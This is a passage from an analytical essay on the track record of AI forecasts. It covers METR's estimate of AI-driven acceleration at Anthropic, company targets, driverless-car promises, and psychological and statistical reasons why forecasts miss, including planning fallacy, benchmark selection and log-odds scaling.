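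All this assumes that METR's estimate is about right, but METR is much less sure of it than the reaction suggests. Its researchers say they wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which is itself a guess, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times.

The main measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which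 would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster programmer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

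Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could help competitors go faster. The redacted evidence may well be more convincing than the public part, but METR says that much of it has several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

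A forecaster who gave a result less than a 4% chance and then sees an imprecise measurement of it should usually conclude that the truth lies between her forecast and the measurement. One of the group's methods doesn't allow for this. It keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November, which gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group published in a hurry and acknowledges that the modelling may contain errors, but doubts any would overturn the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on thezvi, a writer who also expects very fast progress puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little under 50%.

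The most direct counter-evidence comes from records of how companies use AI in their own work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real research tasks at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests imply. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and it is often unclear when they are finished. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic, and Naam has little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If both are right, forecasts that infer automated research directly from test scores fail to account for the difference between well-specified tasks and real ones.

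Many other people shortened their forecasts that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, the more cautious party in the Olympiad bet and now an OpenAI board member, warning of a "reasonable chance" of a major disaster within six months. The magazine describes these forecasters as a small world, and they were largely reacting to one report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

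### Company forecasts and company targets

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this prediction as missed, and for the software industry it clearly was. Anthropic itself came closer. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure is Anthropic's own count, and it comes 14 months after the prediction, eight months past the end of Amodei's range. Still, his prediction was closer to what happened at Anthropic than a prediction of little change would have been.

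In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully.

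OpenAI chose the goal, decided what would count, took the measurements and announced the result, so its success is weak evidence that it forecasts well. A company can also put more staff and computing power behind a target as the date approaches, which an outside forecaster can't do. The 2028 target would be a better test if OpenAI explained now how others could check whether it had been met.

Companies can also understate their progress. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the company's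 models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Admitting to fast progress in a safety document may oblige a company to take further precautions, so a company with reasons to overstate its progress to investors can also have reasons to understate it to regulators.

Loose wording makes many executives' claims hard to grade. AI Forecast Ledger marks Sam Altman's prediction about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 as missed, but he wrote only that people "may" see the first ones do so. It also marks a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton as missed. Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site cites 17% growth in the number of US radiologists between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes a prediction that the profession would shrink, but it doesn't test Hinton's claim about how well machines would read scans.

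### Driverless cars

The promises about driverless cars were more specific and much less accurate. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use the company's self-driving cars within five years. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

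Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, eight years after Brin spoke and only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla started a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. The people making these predictions had the best access to the technology, and all of them expected it too soon. Most were also selling cars or shares, so nobody can tell how much of the error was honest misjudgment.

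Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had nothing to gain from predicting early dates. On 1 January 2018, to counter what he saw as hype, he published a long list of predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. For most items he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for some he gave a year by which it would.

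Brooks said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one limited to fixed stops, good weather and certain hours. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Brooks gave 2032 as the earliest date for a service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within a limited area. Waymo's cars now come close to that in San Francisco, so he probably overestimated the distance by several years, though he stresses that the cars still depend on remote staff when they get stuck.

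His dates for robots have held up well so far. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. In his latest scorecard, from January 2026, he predicts that the hands of robots in use will still be far clumsier than human hands after 2036. Although readers called him a pessimist in 2018, he has since written that he was too optimistic.

His record looks better than it is because of the predictions that give only an earliest date. "Not before 2030" is wrong only if the milestone arrives before 2030, and it counts as correct even if the milestone never arrives. A forecaster who answered "not before 2100" for everything would have a nearly perfect score today. Predictions that also give a latest date, such as his on robot hands, are much more informative, but most of them are still unresolved.

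### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared what several groups had expected over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

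The rule may just about hold for Amodei. Tripling his six-month limit extends it to September 2026, by which time AI may have been writing 90% of Anthropic's code, though not everyone's. The rule fails badly for cars. When Musk promised a million robotaxis, his deadline was at most 20 months away. After three times that long, in April 2024, Tesla had no robotaxi service. Todd considered only the recent period, when most of the leaders' claims were about software.

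Todd also chose the questions, and a different selection suggests the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. It counts five of them as settled, and finds that only one came true and the other four named too early a date. Neither list is a fair sample, because loud predictions tend to be bold and Todd gives most space to dramatic milestones, such as the mathematical results of 2026.

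Questions fixed in advance are a better check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey for 2025 was far too low on only one of the five benchmarks, though respondents were forecasting only one year ahead. The longer-range forecasts from XPT and the early LEAP surveys fit Todd's claim much better, so "nearly everyone was late" is roughly right for forecasts of test scores several years away but too strong for the rest.

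His comparison is also open to the early-resolution trap, because several of the forecasts he counts as too slow were for the end of 2026 or for 2030. He expected the leading companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 and thinks this may prove too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. At least one of his figures also needs care, because he gives 53% as the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% on the hard problems. Both are far above the 23% he had forecast for the end of 2026, so his forecast was too low either way.

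Todd also graded five formal forecasts of his own. Three fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. For example, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year before that. His misses support his argument that almost everyone underestimated AI, so he had less reason to hide them than most people who grade their own predictions. He might still have been too quick to count a borderline forecast as too slow.

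He does say that most forecasters, himself included, were about right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

His assessment of company leaders is the least certain part of his ranking. Superforecasters and experts answered LEAP's written questions with numbers and dates, while the leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, usually without probabilities. Anyone comparing the groups has to decide which of those remarks were forecasts.

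## Why the forecasts miss

People expected driverless cars, laundry-folding robots and a computer chess champion too early, but expected AI to win at Go, write school essays and produce great mathematical proofs too late. A bias that always pushes forecasts in one direction can't explain both sets of errors. Psychologists, philosophers and forecasters have proposed several causes. Most predict a particular kind of mistake, so we can check which parts of the record each one fits.

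### Plans that leave out the delays

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take even when they know their earlier projects ran late. Planners think through the steps of the current job and neglect how long such jobs usually take. Suppose ten unrelated problems could each delay a building, and each has a 10% chance of occurring. The builder can reasonably dismiss any one of them, but the chance of avoiding all ten is only 35%.

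Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who submitted before the records ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, the students predicted an average of only 48.6 days. But those who predicted a longer wait generally did take longer, so the predictions were a good guide to who would finish first.

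In another of their experiments, students were on average 74% sure of finishing a piece of coursework by the time they predicted, but 37% of them did. Students who were told beforehand that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic, so the students probably weren't just trying to make a good impression. When students in a third experiment thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and only 3% were about what might go wrong.

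The researchers removed the bias by having students describe how their past habits might play out this time. On average, those students predicted they would finish a computer assignment in 7.0 days, and they took 7.0. Their individual predictions were still typically off by about two days, the same as for students who had no such help, because some now overestimated the time they needed while others still underestimated it. Correcting a group's average error therefore doesn't show which individual forecasts to change.

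The last experiment is the most relevant to AI. Students about to do the computer assignment expected to finish in 5.5 days but took 6.8. Other students, who read about one of them and predicted when that person would finish, overestimated the time at 8.5 days. Todd ranked AI forecasters similarly, with company leaders predicting milestones slightly too early and superforecasters and the public much too late.

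The resemblance may be a coincidence. Everyone in the experiment knew that the assignment was possible and took about an hour, but nobody knows whether an unsolved problem in AI can be solved or how long it would take. Buehler and colleagues also don't expect onlookers to always be too pessimistic. They point out that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately understate the time and cost to win approval. Carmakers with shares to sell had a similar motive.

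The planning fallacy also applies only to people who have a plan. Rémi Coulom was writing Go programs when he said that beating a top player might take another ten years. OpenAI's researchers didn't expect their own model to solve any of the prize problems they gave it. These people were as close to the work as anyone, but they overestimated the distance, probably because they couldn't see how a machine would reach the milestone. Simon and Newell thought in 1957 that they could see how, and they underestimated the distance. Whether a forecaster believes she knows how to reach a milestone may therefore matter more than whether she works in the field.

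Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to ask how long similar projects took. They admit that this is difficult for something like a cure for leukaemia, which has few useful precedents, and many AI milestones have the same problem. It can help to compare overruns instead of totals. An analyst can compare the percentages by which two new technologies went over budget, even if their development costs have nothing in common. Similarly, a forecaster can ask how far AI companies' earlier target dates slipped. Todd did this when he suggested allowing up to three times as long, though that would have been far too little for robotaxis.

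### Early success

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were mistaking a good start for steady progress towards the goal. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he described a repeated pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

In 1956, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board. Two years later, Newell, Simon and a colleague, whose own chess program wasn't yet fully debugged, wrote that existing programs needed only "moderate extrapolation" to reach the problem-solving power they had predicted. Their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not.

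The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained why machine translation researchers had felt that a working system was close. They had solved many problems in the first year, but those were the simplest ones. Suppose a task consists of 100 problems, and researchers solve 80 of them in a year. At that pace, the other 20 would take three months. If each one takes ten times as long as the earlier problems did, they will take two and a half years.

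Dreyfus later called this mistake a first-step fallacy, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The term fits the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s well, and a milder case occurred in 2025. After OpenAI's o3 did well on FrontierMath, an analyst at Epoch AI expected the best score to pass 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The best score that year was 40.7%. He thinks he read too much into o3's performance, and that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. But the harder problems didn't delay AI for long, since the best score was above 90% nine months later.

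Besides criticising other people's forecasts, Dreyfus argued that some kinds of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and noted that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Digital computers have since won at chess and Go and written good essays. His defenders can fairly reply that today's systems learn from examples, whereas he was criticising programs that followed rules people had written. But because researchers may switch methods in this way, a stalled method is a poor guide to how far away a milestone is.

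### What people find easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was easier to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He thought this was because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, which now feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will expect robots too early and mathematics too late.

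The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry decades before one could generate and prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

Games don't fit the explanation, however. They are mostly abstract tasks, which Moravec would expect machines to do well, yet researchers expected too much progress on them. The evidence on robots is also thin, because the survey had only three robot tasks. Driverless cars are a better example, but Moravec's observation, the planning fallacy and the wish to sell cars could each explain why companies promised them too early, so it is unclear from this example which cause mattered most. Rodney Brooks, who builds robots, gave late dates for dexterous robot hands, and those dates have held up so far.

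### Tests that look hard

Forecasters can also judge a test by how hard it feels and ignore how fast scores are rising. A few dozen respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 explained their forecasts in writing. Epoch AI found that respondents often justified their Cybench forecasts by saying the test was hard, without extending the existing trend. The median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. It isn't clear how respondents chose a specific score based on the test's difficulty.

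Many of these respondents also thought that companies would keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. That would lower the best published score even if AI was improving quickly. The low forecasts may therefore have reflected expectations about company behaviour as much as about difficulty, but both explanations are based on one reading of a small number of comments.

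Other forecasts seem to have been low because people imagined how a human would do the task. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, some respondents expected slow progress because language models were bad at interpreting images. But an AI system can do much of the test without using the graphical interface. On FrontierMath, a system can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument, where a mathematician would want a proof. Deep Blue's designers had found a similar shortcut for chess.

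Respondents made a related mistake about OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model could reach the higher rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop anything truly new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. Respondents gave the higher rating only a 30% chance because they also didn't expect models to help beginners much.

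Looking at a trend doesn't always prevent this error. When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021, they found that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger. They concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models (quoted in Planned Obsolescence). About 18 months later, the best score was 50%. Better techniques did arrive, so the researchers may have been right, but anyone who took their statement to mean a long wait was badly wrong.

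### Old scores and old trends

Some forecasters started from outdated scores. After the o3 announcement, AI Digest took several weeks to update the scores it showed to respondents. Epoch AI found that some people had therefore started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, when the record was already 71.7%. This should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast on that test was too high, so other errors must have outweighed this one.

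The outdated starting figure explains about 40% of the error in the revenue forecasts, if respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the figure they were shown. The rest came from expecting too little growth. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from the true December figure would have given $21.8 billion.

Forecasters can also judge current AI capabilities correctly but misjudge how fast they will improve. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's fast progress would continue or slow to the older pace. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast.

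Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted at each rate, starting from the 142 points that OpenAI's o1 model scored in December 2024.

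| Assumed rise per year | Predicted best score, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 8 points (the older trend) | 156 |
| 11.5 points (halfway) | 162 |
| 15 points (the newer trend) | 168 |

The best score in September 2026 was 167. The halfway forecast was about four months behind, a small error for a forecast made 21 months ahead, but the older trend was most of a year behind.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well several curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to on four measures of progress. Three measures showed strong signs of acceleration. The curve that did best on those three had separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving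 two to three times as fast. The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only about 40%, in October 2024, and Epoch AI warns that its own index is unreliable before 2023.

Todd's halfway forecasts followed good statistical advice. Kahneman and Tversky recommend moving a prediction towards the average for similar cases when outcomes are hard to predict, because an unusually good result is usually partly luck. For example, a company that did exceptionally well last year will probably do less well this year. But this advice assumes that the old average still applies. If a new training method has changed the rate of progress, including earlier years in the average makes the forecast worse. In early 2025, there was only about a year of data to show whether the rate had changed.

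Some people still expect a slowdown. A 2026 LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimates that METR's time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing power. The index shows no slowdown so far, and Epoch AI describes a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's measurements can't settle whether growth is slowing, because they became unreliable above 16 hours.

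### FrontierMath on two scales

Even a forecaster who expects progress to continue at the same rate has to decide how to measure that rate. The best score on FrontierMath rose 38.7 percentage points during 2025, from 2% to 40.7%. Gaining the same number of points in 2026 would bring it to 79% by the end of the year.

Extending past scores in a straight line would soon take them past 100%, and equal steps in a score needn't be equal steps in ability, especially near 0% or 100%. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he overlooked this. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

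A common way to allow for this is to use log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, so a score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, or 0.02. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction.

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 2% has −3.89 and a score of 40.7% has −0.38. FrontierMath therefore rose by 3.51 in 2025. Adding another 3.51 gives 3.14, which converts back to a score of 96%. (Adding to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, here by about 34.)

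The starting score of 2% is debatable, however, because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so a forecaster could count that jump as part of 2024. The table therefore adds two versions that start from o3's score, one using Epoch AI's measurement and one using OpenAI's.

| Score at the start of 2025 | End of 2026, adding the same points | End of 2026, adding the same log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the best before o3 | 79% | 96% |
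| 18.7%, Epoch AI's best result for o3 | 63% | 67% |
| 24%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 57% | 60% |

The starting point affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did. Starting from 24% instead of 2% lowers the log-odds forecast by 36 points, while changing the curve shifts the forecast by at most 17 points, and by only 3 when starting from 24%. On the log-odds scale, the o3 announcement accounts for more than three-quarters of the rise from 2% to 40.7%. Forecasting 2026 therefore depended mainly on judging whether AI would make another jump that large, which neither curve could predict.

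Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026, close to the highest forecast in the table and three months early. Part of the rise may come from better questions, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problem set in June. This single result also doesn't show that log-odds are the right scale. *General capability*, a forum post about how to measure AI progress, argues that no available scale is really satisfactory, since a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Epoch AI's index has the same problem, because the size of its units depends on its builders' assumptions.

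### Why benchmarks fall early

Researchers usually design a benchmark to be just too hard for current systems, because a test that every system passes or fails completely is no use for comparing them. MMLU's creators made its multiple-choice exams harder than earlier language tests because AI had already outscored people on several of those. According to Planned Obsolescence, an expert in each subject would score about 89.8% on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% two and a half years after the test came out.

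Once a benchmark is well known, companies also start to aim for it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Practical goals such as driverless cars are different because people want them whether or not the technology is nearly ready, so nobody has selected them for being within reach.

Benchmark tasks are also usually tidier than the work they represent. RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, gives quick feedback and seldom requires a system to manage several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. An AI system can therefore reach a high score well before it can do the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics do. Epoch AI largely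 agrees, but points to revenue as a possible exception, because the leading companies' annualised revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025.

Selection explains why benchmarks are solved quickly, but it causes forecasting errors only when forecasters don't allow for it. Some respondents to the 2025 survey allowed for it by arguing that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise quickly, because companies were competing on the benchmark and because scores tend to climb fast once they start to move. Their median forecast was too high.

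Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the first impressive tasks AI manages will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. The tasks achieved so far are therefore a biased sample, as in the early-resolution trap. Success at them may reveal more about those tasks than about AI in general, as Yudkowsky thinks was true of chess.

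### Fifty years away

Yudkowsky's main argument is that even the best experts may see no sign that a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

According to Yudkowsky, an expert who says a milestone is fifty years away often means that she can't see how to reach it, and she would feel the same if it were two years away. People outside the leading project know even less, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most researchers have only the field's average knowledge. Researchers also judge the difficulty using today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years ago the whole field could do no more with neural networks than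 one graduate student can now do in a week. The most common answer was five.

He also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that AI wouldn't score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and it reached about 70% within months.

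Yudkowsky concludes that the panel's long forecasts didn't come from any model of how AI progresses. He may be right, but the panelists were sensible to hesitate over the two-year question, and he credits them for it.

The Wright and Fermi examples are also a selected sample, so they don't show that experts are usually surprised, as these two were. Many people who said "fifty years" about some invention were right or too optimistic, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and nobody remembers them. One reader of his essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If Wright meant even odds within fifty years, with the same chance every year, he gave flight about a 3% chance of arriving within two years. Fermi left a 10% chance that he was wrong.

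People who follow AI today also have regular measurements of it, which puts them in a better position than most people in 1901. Someone with no access to a laboratory could have extended the trend in Epoch AI's index from the end of 2024 and come within a point or so of the best score in September 2026. Trend lines also did at least as well as the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he relied on the faster trend and stopped treating equal rises in a score as equal progress.

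Such measurements give much less warning of what AI will do with its new ability. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having original ideas. Rising scores during 2026 showed that AI was improving quickly at mathematics. But Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026, the same month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, so anyone waiting for AI to finish the test before expecting new mathematics had almost no warning.

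## Whether near-term accuracy carries over to distant goals

Correctly predicting this year's benchmark scores makes a forecaster's date for general AI more credible only if forecasters with other dates would have predicted different scores. Suppose one forecaster expects general AI in 2030 and another in 2060, and both extend the same trend line to predict next year's best score. If the trend holds, both will be right about the score, so the result won't help us choose between their dates.

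The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allowed a direct test, because its participants also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute split them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents' accuracy was also unrelated to the dates they gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

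Accurate forecasters turned up among both the worried and the sceptical, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. One side's estimates may still be far closer to the truth, but the forecasters' scores don't show which.

The test was also weak because its 38 questions, few of them about AI, give a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations. Suppose real forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with some view about the future, and scores on these questions have a correlation of 0.4 with real skill. The scores and the view would have a correlation of only about 0.12, which chance can easily produce among 169 people.

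The AI questions alone slightly favour the forecasters who were more worried about AI. Karger and colleagues report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and the AI experts also gave higher probabilities to the four AI results. But those four results count as little more than one independent test, and someone who is right about how fast AI improves can still be wrong about how dangerous it will be.

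More XPT questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one and so reveal almost nothing about which group is more accurate. Other questions cover the share of people in richer countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the US economy. The results will show whether people who were accurate two or three years ahead are also accurate eight years ahead, though that is still far short of 2050 or 2100.

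### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Hardly any AI forecasts made 20 years ahead have both a stated probability and a known outcome, so most evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that far ahead comes from other fields. Kott and Perconti (2018) scored one set of forecasts themselves and reviewed several others in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The overall figure for the 1967 list is from Muehlhauser (2017).

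| Forecasts | Made | Due | Number | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical innovations | 1967 | 2000 | 100 | About 45% |
| Mental health care | 1981 | 2011 | 18 | 72% |
| Military technology | 1990s | Mostly 2020 | 81 | 76%, with partial credit |
| Technology events at least 11 years away | Various | Various | Not given | 14% |

The 1967 list comes from *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as right if its average rating was in the top two grades. Kahn and Wiener did well on business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, but badly on human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

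They had also written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90% to 95% of the items would come true, though this isn't certain. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so they presumably gave the main list higher odds. If so, they were badly overconfident, since fewer than half of the items on the main list came true.

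Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% of those in other fields. He suggested that forecasters did better on computers and communications because these technologies were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable, which gave them a trend to extend.

Kott and Perconti found a similar split. They had ten senior US Army scientists judge forecasts from five works, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems scored 87% on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. That is mildly encouraging for AI, which is also a technology for processing information. But the best-rated items of 1967 mostly extended existing technologies, such as computers, lasers and satellites, whereas general AI, like hibernation,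 would be new.

The hit rates differ so much partly because the scorers used different rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as predicted if a working system existed anywhere in the world by the due date, no matter how early it had appeared. Fye and colleagues, whose study produced the 14%, required the event to fall within 30% of the predicted wait, so a 20-year forecast was right only if the event came between years 14 and 26. Rémi Coulom's ten-year forecast for Go, which came true in about two, would count as correct under the first rule but not the second.

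Kott and Perconti also removed hedges from the forecasts, changing "it is possible" to "will". They didn't look for technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they acknowledge is a serious omission. A forecaster who listed only projects close to completion would score nearly 100% by their method. The method would also miss the most common error in recent AI forecasts, where a milestone arrives when hardly anyone expected it.

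In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence and found little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others are precise, but the data to check them are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that could be used to check it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

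As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises had never gone back to check the forecasts, so the participants had little reason to try hard. Very few studies could show why some forecasters did better than others, and anyone who wants to use a short-term record to choose whom to believe about 2050 needs such studies.

### Skill that lasted 25 years

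The closest thing to a test of this is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-informed generalists estimated the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. They also answered similar questions about changes to national borders. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

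*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses these results, reports how well forecasters distinguished countries that acquired nuclear weapons from countries that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that acquired them than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. At 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. In forecasts about borders, where specialists had no lead even at short range, accuracy fell faster as the range increased.

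In one subject, then, people who had an advantage on five-year forecasts kept it on 25-year forecasts. This is the best evidence that near-term accuracy can carry over, but it has limits that matter for AI. The measure depends only on the order of the probabilities. A forecaster who gave 2% to every country that went on to acquire weapons and 1% to every other country would score a perfect 1.0, even though 2% was far too low. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of doing well. Tetlock and colleagues remark that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely to build a bomb than Iceland. They add that the samples were small and the forecasters were rushed.

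Their paper also describes how someone can forecast accurately over five years but not over 25. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People tend to underestimate how fast such chances add up, and may give nearly the same figure for 25 years as for five. A forecaster with this habit would have a good short-term record on AI and still greatly underestimate the chance of a milestone being reached in the next few decades.

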